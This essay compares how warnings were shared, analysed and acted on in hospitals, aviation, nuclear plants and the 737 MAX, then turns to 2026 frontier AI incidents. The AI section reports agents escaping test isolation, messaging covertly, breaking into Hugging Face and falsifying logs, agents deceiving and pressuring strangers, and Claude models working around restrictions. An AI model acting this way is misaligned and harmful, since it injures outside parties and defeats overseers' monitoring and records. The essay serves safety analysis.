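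Other data look better. Eldridge, Wang and colleagues (2022) checked the records of about 245,000 American patients for a fixed list of injuries. Between 2010 and 2019 the rate fell by 36% for patients with heart attacks and for those having major surgery, and by 39% for those with pneumonia. It did not fall for patients with most other conditions. So some hospital care became safer, but little evidence connects this to incident reports. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the injuries to patients in its sample.

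Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both airlines and hospitals, blames the way health services adopted incident reporting. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), he argues that they concentrated on collecting as many reports as possible and often treated the total as a measure of safety. Airlines use reports mainly to notice new risks. A small team of specialists decides which ones to investigate, brings together the people who can make changes, and checks that they do. A hospital that copies only the form and the database accumulates reports about problems it already knows about, such as patients falling out of bed.

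This comparison between hospitals and airlines isolates the power and incentive to impose fixes better than it isolates any of the other five conditions. Both industries share reports and can investigate failures afterwards. But two other conditions also differ. Patients vary much more than flights do, and when a sick person gets worse, it is often hard to tell whether the treatment or the disease caused it.

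The difference is smaller in anaesthesia. Anaesthetists work in the same hospitals and on the same patients as other doctors, but their task is more standard and mistakes often show within minutes. For *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), Cooper, Newbower and colleagues interviewed 47 practitioners about errors and close calls and collected 359 preventable incidents. Most involved human error, such as failing to notice that a breathing tube had come loose. In 1985 Harvard's teaching hospitals began requiring continuous monitoring of breathing and circulation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards the next year, and some insurers offered lower premiums to doctors who followed them.

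Deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell sharply. Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012) combined 87 studies from around the world and estimated 357 deaths per million operations before the 1970s, 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and 34 in the 1990s and 2000s. But most of the first fall, of 85%, came before the new standards, so better drugs, equipment and training probably matter more than the study of near misses. The later fall, of about a third, fits Macrae's argument better, though a randomised trial of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, found no clear reduction in deaths among 20,802 patients. At 52 deaths per million, only about one patient in that trial would have died from the anaesthetic, so it was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent such deaths.

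## Accidents that followed recorded warnings

The hazard behind the crash of TWA flight 514 had been on record for years, and investigators of later disasters have often found something similar. In 1979 the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the companies involved had, in important cases, failed to gather enough safety information, analyse what they had, or act on it. Investigators of such accidents can ask who knew what beforehand and why nothing changed.

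### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south beside the Potomac River on a charted path called Route 4. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was about to land at Reagan National Airport on the opposite bank. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above the river, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter.

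Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter above the east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed over the water. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller he had the jet in sight, but his crew never realised they were about to hit it.

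A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same place in May 2013. The airliner came within 200 feet of the helicopter and had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The NTSB found many later warnings in records from the area around the airport:

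| Record | Period | Number | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of near misses with helicopters | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of near misses between helicopters and airplanes | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021–24 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Airliners and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
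| The same, within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Automatic alerts about aircraft flying close together | June 2022 – May 2025 | 874 | 24 |

These numbers overlap, so adding them up would count some events several times. Most of the 390 encounters a month were probably routine passes in which a pilot could see the other aircraft, and some of the 874 alerts came after the collision. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted, so the NTSB set up a group to examine the data. But by every measure except the controllers' reports, airliners and helicopters came worryingly close more than once a month.

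Helicopters also often flew too high. Radar data for the 13 months before the collision show 523 flights along the stretch of Route 4 where it happened, and 260 of them exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

### Who had the warnings

The controllers in the airport's tower understood the danger best. In 2013 they formed a helicopter working group, which met local operators and reviewed incidents. In 2022 the group used the automatic alerts to help choose three "hotspots", which it proposed marking on the helicopter pilots' chart. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33.

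The Army knew much less. Its database of near misses held 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport. Pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, the pooled database of airline safety records, and did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. Several of its pilots believed that staying below 200 feet would keep them clear of landing airliners.

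PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar data on close encounters. Neither the airline nor the pilots' and controllers' unions had found a heightened risk of collision in the safety data they reviewed.

ASIAS was missing some of the collision-warning data for the area where the aircraft collided. The collision-warning system on airliners does not tell pilots to climb or descend once they descend below about 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms. It still gives milder alerts at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them. ASIAS analysts therefore noticed some risk near two bridges, but not closer to the runway.

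The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to almost all of these records. Its officials acknowledged at an NTSB hearing that they had missed the signs, according to the board's chair, Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

### Why Route 4 stayed where it was

Three former members of the controllers' group told the NTSB that, after the 2013 near collision, the group proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. One, who knew of no reply, said the tower's manager had received the proposal. Another recalled being told that the route had to stay for reasons of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not find the proposal or any response to it, so this account depends on the members' memories.

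The proposal to mark hotspots is better documented. The manager of the FAA's charting office testified that the office received it in 2023 and turned it down because the term "hotspot" applied to places on the ground. The office did accept the group's proposal to reduce noise by changing the boundaries of some helicopter zones.

FAA staff reviewed the 874 automatic alerts one at a time and classed none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several near collisions during the same period. Homendy explains that reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so two aircraft could pass very close without breaking a rule. The reviewers did not normally look up pilots' voluntary reports either.

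Two other procedures could have exposed the problem. The FAA requires a yearly review of each helicopter chart, but it could not produce a record of any review of the Washington chart. In 2022 it introduced a process for finding patterns in close encounters, then withdrew it for revision after three months.

Separating the aircraft properly would have slowed traffic at a crowded airport, because controllers would have had to make helicopters wait or send airliners around again. In 2023 the centre that handled approaches asked to lower the limit on arrivals, but its manager said the request was not passed higher up because it was "too political". The NTSB also found that helicopter crews had become used to requesting visual separation before they had seen the other aircraft, a habit it described as normalization of deviance.

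Better equipment might have made up for the badly placed route. A receiver that picks up other aircraft's broadcasts, known as ADS-B In, could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision instead of about 20. The NTSB had recommended this equipment 17 times since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's account of the NTSB's January 2026 meeting. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start work on requiring it, then repealed the instruction in 2018. Less than three months before the collision, the FAA repeated that its existing rules were adequate.

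In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first lists the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The NTSB also blames heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew, the overloaded controllers, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

The helicopter chart was a response to a near miss in the 1980s. Controllers at the same airport cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off at about the same time, and the airliner's captain had to brake so late that the aircraft stopped on the grass beyond the runway. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published one in 1986. The FAA learned from that event but did not keep checking whether the routes were still safe.

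### What the FAA did afterwards

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport two days after the collision. That March, about six weeks after the collision, it permanently closed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 (FAA, 2025). By the controllers' account, their proposal to move the route had made no progress for almost twelve years.

The FAA also cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised them to 30, and added staff to the tower. It later suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near busy airports across the country, which it says goes further than the NTSB recommended. Controllers there must now use radar to keep the aircraft a set distance apart. In May 2026 the agency said it had addressed several of the NTSB's recommendations and would address several more by the end of the year, but that some would need new rules or technical standards.

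The NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), wrote in July in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was no closer to closing many of the serious gaps that had contributed to the collision. *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash* (Blair, 2026) reports that congressional leaders announced an agreement on 7 December 2026 on a bill that would require ADS-B In by 2031. If the bill passes and airlines meet the deadline, they will have the equipment 25 years after the NTSB first recommended it.

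### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. Pressure in the reactor fell, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. Operators took the rising water level in the tank to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and interfered with the emergency cooling.

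The operators recognised the leak and closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so the event had no serious consequences. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC both investigated the event, but the President's Commission found that neither told other plants what operators should do in this situation. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The engineer proposed clearer instructions for operators. Another department asked whether these might cause a different problem, and the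 company still had not settled the question when the accident happened.

At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor near full power. The operators also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. They did not close the backup valve for more than two hours, by which time the core was badly damaged.

This case is unusually clear because the two plants had reactors from the same manufacturer and their operators made the same mistake. A short instruction to every plant with this type of reactor would probably have been enough. It would have cost far less than a new reactor design, so expense does not explain the delay.

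### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

In November 1975, part of a reactor core melted at the Leningrad nuclear plant, which used the same RBMK reactor type as Chernobyl. Afterwards, new rules limited how far operators could withdraw the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. If the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods remained in the core, the plant's chief engineer had to approve further operation. If it fell below 15, operators had to shut the reactor down.

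Staff at Chernobyl understood these limits as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, according to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International. They did not know that the limits also protected them from a fault in the shutdown system.

Tests revealed that fault in December 1983 at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. Each control rod had a graphite section beneath the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite, so the chain reaction there briefly sped up. The effect was small if only a few rods moved, but dangerous if operators had raised nearly all of them and then lowered them together.

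On 26 April 1986, the equivalent of only about eight control rods remained in the core of Chernobyl's fourth reactor. When operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods descended and power surged. The reactor exploded within seconds.

The designers knew about the fault, and some people at the plant must have known too, because one of the tests took place at Chernobyl, so the common claim that the authorities hid it from the plant is too simple. But the reactor's operators had no clear explanation of what the test result meant for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called the lack of feedback from operating experience, and poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, critical factors in the accident. Secrecy made this worse. The blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* quotes a history according to which Soviet authorities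 withheld information about earlier accidents even from the industry's own managers and operators.

Engineers had also planned modifications to the reactors, but the plants carried them out slowly or not at all, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*. Many specialists apparently assumed that a reactor would never enter the state in which the fault mattered. The limit on withdrawn rods was supposed to prevent that state, but the operators did not know how important the limit was.

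### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They regained control by cutting power to the motor that adjusts the tail, but did not mention this in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the problem had been.

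After the first MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for cutting power to the motor that moves the tail to their flight manuals. Its analysts also estimated that, unless Boeing corrected the software, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people. The crew cut the power but could not move the tail by hand at such high speed, and switched the motor back on. Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

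The estimate of fifteen crashes covered an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. If each flew for 30 years, that would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 were in service in early 2019, so the chance of another crash within a year would have been a little under 4%. Someone who expected a correction within months could have considered that risk acceptable and left the aircraft in service.

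But the first crash had already cast doubt on such a low rate. The MAX had been in service for less than 18 months and accumulated fewer than 200 aircraft-years. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of losing an aircraft that early would have been about 2%. The new instructions gave the FAA some reason to expect fewer crashes, but the instructions worked only if pilots diagnosed the fault and responded correctly within seconds.

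In this case, unlike the others, the regulator had quantified the danger. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, when a US House of Representatives committee released it.

### Where the warnings stopped

Each warning could fail to reach the people who needed it, fail to receive a proper analysis, or fail to lead to a change:

| Accident | Not shared | Not analysed | Not acted on |
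|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Helicopter operators rarely learned that they had triggered airliners' alerts | FAA reviewers looked for broken rules, not for patterns of danger | The FAA kept Route 4 and left the hotspots off the chart |
| Three Mile Island | Other plants received no guidance after Davis-Besse | Company engineers did analyse the event | Babcock & Wilcox never settled on new instructions |
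| Chernobyl | Operators did not know why the rod limit mattered | Specialists dismissed the dangerous conditions as implausible | Plants delayed changes to the reactors |
| 737 MAX | The first Lion Air crew's log left out how they had regained control | The FAA estimated the risk, but relied on pilots to respond correctly | The FAA let the aircraft fly until after the second crash |

The categories overlap, since Babcock & Wilcox didn't share its engineer's warning because it failed to decide what to do about it. Sharing also matters more in some cases than in others. One helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures after learning that its flights were setting off airliners' alerts, so telling people about the alerts could alone have reduced at least some of the danger there.

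Still, in all four cases an organisation that could have reduced the danger had a specific warning before the last accident. More reports would have done little to help the FAA, which already had thousands of records from Washington, or Babcock & Wilcox, which had a memo describing the accident before it happened. Evidence from hospitals supports the same conclusion.

### Why case studies exaggerate how often people ignore warnings

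These four accidents can't show what share of warnings organisations ignore, because investigators chose them, like the shuttle disasters, for their bad outcomes. Suppose an industry records 100 serious hazards, removes 90, and then has a disaster caused by one of the other ten. Investigators will find an ignored warning. They would also find one after a disaster in an industry that had removed only ten of its 100 hazards.

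Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an unfamiliar historical conflict. Some also read how it had supposedly ended, and they rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Investigators can make the same mistake, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

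The warnings near Washington were much harder to pick out at the time. The 90 mandatory reports about helicopters were among 172,518 from the airport's airspace, about one in 1,900. The airport's rate of cockpit instructions to climb or descend was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. Anyone using that rate to decide where to look first would have started with other airports, since 113 of the 257 compared had higher rates.

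However, the lack of a collision was weak evidence of safety. After 15,214 close encounters without one, we could be 95% confident only that the chance of a collision was below 3/15,214, or about one in 5,000, per encounter. This calculation uses the same formula as for reactors without core damage, and assumes that the encounters were independent and equally dangerous. At 390 encounters a month, a chance of one in 5,000 would mean a collision about every 13 months.

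Warnings that name a specific danger before the accident are less open to hindsight bias. The controllers marked the place where the aircraft later collided as one of only three hotspots, and the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox described how a stuck valve could damage a core. The account of the 2013 proposal to move Route 4 is more open to this bias, because it comes from interviews after the crash.

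Investigators can also be wrong about causes. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers relied on what Soviet officials had told them and blamed the Chernobyl accident mainly on the plant's operators. In 1992 they revised their account to put much more emphasis on the reactor's design. A study of ignored warnings based on the first report would have missed the most important ones, which were about the design.

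Successful responses to warnings receive far less attention. After the Washington collision, the FAA searched for other places where helicopters and airplanes often came close. It lowered the usual flight path around Van Nuys airport in California by 200 feet, and early data showed fewer collision alerts for airliners landing at nearby Burbank. Nobody will be able to identify a crash that this prevented. To learn how often warnings lead to fixes, researchers would have to collect proposals such as the controllers' hotspots from many airports before knowing where any crash would happen. They would then compare the airports where the FAA accepted the proposals with those where it refused.

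## Incidents and incident reporting in frontier AI development

A series of incidents in 2026 produced the first detailed public record of how AI developers detect, investigate and disclose serious failures. But outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for frontier AI, because they have no equivalent of the flight counts that let analysts rank airports by their collision warnings.

### What to count and who has the figures

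Exposure for AI could mean the number of queries people send, the number of models in use, or the hours worked by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The choice can determine whether the incident rate appears to rise or fall. Suppose agents cause 10 incidents in a million six-minute tasks one year and 20 incidents in a million hour-long tasks the next. The rate per task has doubled, but the rate per hour has fallen by 80%. Even hours are a poor unit, because an agent that can only read files has fewer ways to do damage than one with a company's passwords.

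Companies hold most of these figures, and governments have little reason to ask for them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that their thresholds depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. None of the rules creates duties based on how much people use the model afterwards. Large providers could probably measure use, since 15 of the 20 methods Ansari reviewed for monitoring, checking or restricting it already have a commercial basis. Measuring use would be much harder for models that people download and run on their own computers.

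Two results from July 2026 show how much a rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed runs of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). TechFeed reports that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one cyber test, or about one in 12, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

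AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the difference is weak evidence about which models are more dangerous, because AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be offline, and the models reached the internet only where somebody had set up the connection wrongly. A fairer denominator for Anthropic would be the number of runs with a working connection, which must be smaller than 141,006.

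Anthropic later did a much larger search, which no outsider could have done. By September it had scanned 481 million transcripts, and the number of known incidents had risen from three to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It reviewed 9.2 million of the transcripts a second time and found no similar or worse cases.

Public databases cannot fill the gap. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) analysed the AI Incident Database, which universities, companies and non-profit groups maintain, when it contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The reports come from journalism, academic papers and official investigations, so a failure usually enters the database only if someone outside the company hears and writes about it. The total can therefore rise without any increase in danger, as it can with pilots'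 reports.

The databases also define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a definition that requires actual harm. There is also no rule for when one incident ends and another begins, so AISI's test could count as one incident, ten (one for each run) or 19 (one for each separate action AISI catalogued).

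### How driverless cars differ

Driverless cars show that a new AI technology can have usable accident statistics. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under the current version, they have five days to report the most serious crashes and report lesser ones monthly. The order does not require them to report mileage, but California requires companies testing such cars to report how far the cars drive. Waymo, the largest American operator, also publishes its own mileage totals.

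Researchers can therefore calculate a crash rate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars with human driving in the same cities, and found that the Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crashes against legally required reports.

Regulators have also punished a company for an incomplete report. In October 2023, a car knocked down a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty.

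A mile in a driverless car is also a more uniform unit than an hour of work by a general-purpose agent. Developers could make their unit more uniform by choosing a narrow job, such as changing code in a company's own software, and counting failures per thousand tasks of similar length. This would give a failure rate for that job, though not for frontier AI as a whole.

### What the law requires developers to report

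The EU and two American states have written duties to report serious AI incidents into law. Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Near misses left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Any event that could have caused these harms but did not |
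| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Most events without injury, including theft of a model, and deception during tests designed to provoke it |
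| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours, according to the governor's office | The same as California |

The EU's definition covers fewer near misses because it requires harm. But the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, before legislators adopted California's definition.

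California's clause on deception is the only one of these legal duties that clearly covers an event in which nobody is harmed. It applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so it would not cover AISI's test, in which an agent deceived strangers on the internet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to falsify records of their actions, which could qualify, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

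An industry can learn from near misses without a legal duty to report them, since pilots report most of theirs voluntarily and in confidence. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for voluntary, confidential reporting either. They also acknowledge that requiring reports of everything has a drawback, because officials must read each report and can handle only so many.

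The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compares 24 countries on 22 measures of preparation for frontier AI risks. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for detecting and monitoring risks, and around 40% had them for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Only about a quarter, or roughly six countries, had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

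The writing group came from the organisation, which is based in China, and from Chinese institutions. It used only public information up to the end of August, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. But it scored incident reporting and near-miss sharing together, so a country could score well mainly because of its rules for reporting actual harm. Fewer than six countries could therefore have a working system for near misses.

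### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 began during tests at OpenAI. Its agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity problems separately and offline, but they got around the controls, exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained some private data and later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

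OpenAI had warnings well before this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed some of the security flaws and let the tests restart. Agents set up a new board within about a day.

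Hugging Face detected the intrusion, disclosed it on 16 July and contacted the FBI before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nearly eight weeks after the first warnings. One part of OpenAI had information that another part needed, as had happened at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement quickly once it understood what had happened. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July and an update a week later that added four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies pressed for more, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release details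 that the whole industry could study. The full report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice.

OpenAI also brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack.

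The share of agents that joined the message board could not be calculated precisely, even in this inquiry, because OpenAI redacted some figures about the scale of the experiments. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The share would be about 4% if there were 30,000 agents and 1.3% if there were 90,000.

METR's terms also differed from those of an aviation inquiry. The NTSB decides what to investigate and can compel companies to hand over evidence, whereas OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The scope excluded the models' earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's network and the company's planned fixes, so METR could not check whether those fixes addressed the causes.

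METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be careful about criticizing it harshly.

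OpenAI was more open in practice than these terms required. METR had planned one two-day visit, but after its researchers complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete records. Both sides agreed on how to describe most redactions, and METR stated that none, except those it noted, had removed anything important to its conclusions.

### AISI's test and Anthropic's delayed discovery

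AISI discovered its incident faster, three days after the behaviour started. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour they had stopped the test and isolated the machines. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

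Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. One bad run could therefore have made others more likely, so the gap between the two models is weaker evidence of a difference between them than it would be if the runs had been independent.

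In August, AISI published an account in which it blamed some of its own decisions. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, given the agents open internet access and relied on general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. It has since begun restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring, and it is searching older tests for similar behaviour. It also notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and planned an independent review by METR.

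Anthropic took longer to find one of its own cases. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

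In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". None of the three reporting laws clearly covers a false tip that injures nobody.

### Whether investigators can find the causes

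AI investigators have a great advantage over aviation investigators because they can rerun an incident. They can give the same model the same situation, change one detail and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with one of its incidents, altering the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. The model, Mythos 5, still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A belief that it was in a simulation therefore could not fully explain the original attack.

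AISI published a follow-up on its own incident in October. When it replayed the incident, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, though the model often described such attacks as harmful when asked about them separately. Aviation investigators have no equivalent method, because they cannot put a pilot through a fatal approach hundreds of times, changing a single instruction, to find out what caused the error.

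The remedy for an incident depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action is not enough to show that a model meant to act against its developer's wishes, because the model may have had a harmless reason. A simple filter might prevent a mistake, but a model that was deliberately evading control could find a way around it, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

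Many records that would help investigators are private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. Such records are also not always reliable. METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined after the Hugging Face attack. The cases it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out that agents had altered other logs without leaving a trace.

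METR also could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so its researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents sometimes made errors that went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to accept the attackers' own explanations. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

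METR, an outside organization, improved on OpenAI's explanation of the attack. In its first notice, OpenAI wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many already had what they needed to pass, but had wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got it. A company that accepted the first explanation might only have hidden the answers better, leaving agents with the same reason to attack.

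OpenAI also reports a cause that it can fix. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems (about 22%), and some of these may have been impossible. But 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping.

The company also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during part of the training. Its explanation is plausible, but training was outside METR's scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggests retraining without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

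### Who can impose a fix

After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It isolated its tests more strictly. For its more capable models, it now requires monitors that read the agents' reasoning whenever the agents use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can approve a restart.

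These changes address known causes, and OpenAI accepted delays and significant costs to make them. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors may be worse at catching an incident unlike this one.

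*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes Anthropic made, including a system that blocks a model, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. In October the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

But the companies chose these measures themselves, and a company under pressure from competitors could reverse them. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and the NRC can shut down a reactor. INPO had no such legal power, but it could press plant owners through its grades. The 2026 incidents led to public criticism and demands for more information, but no regulator had ordered the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced.

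### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside scrutiny became more regular in the autumn. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had described a system of one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Developers strongly influenced the timing and scope of assessments that used confidential information, and what the assessors could publish.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

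OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

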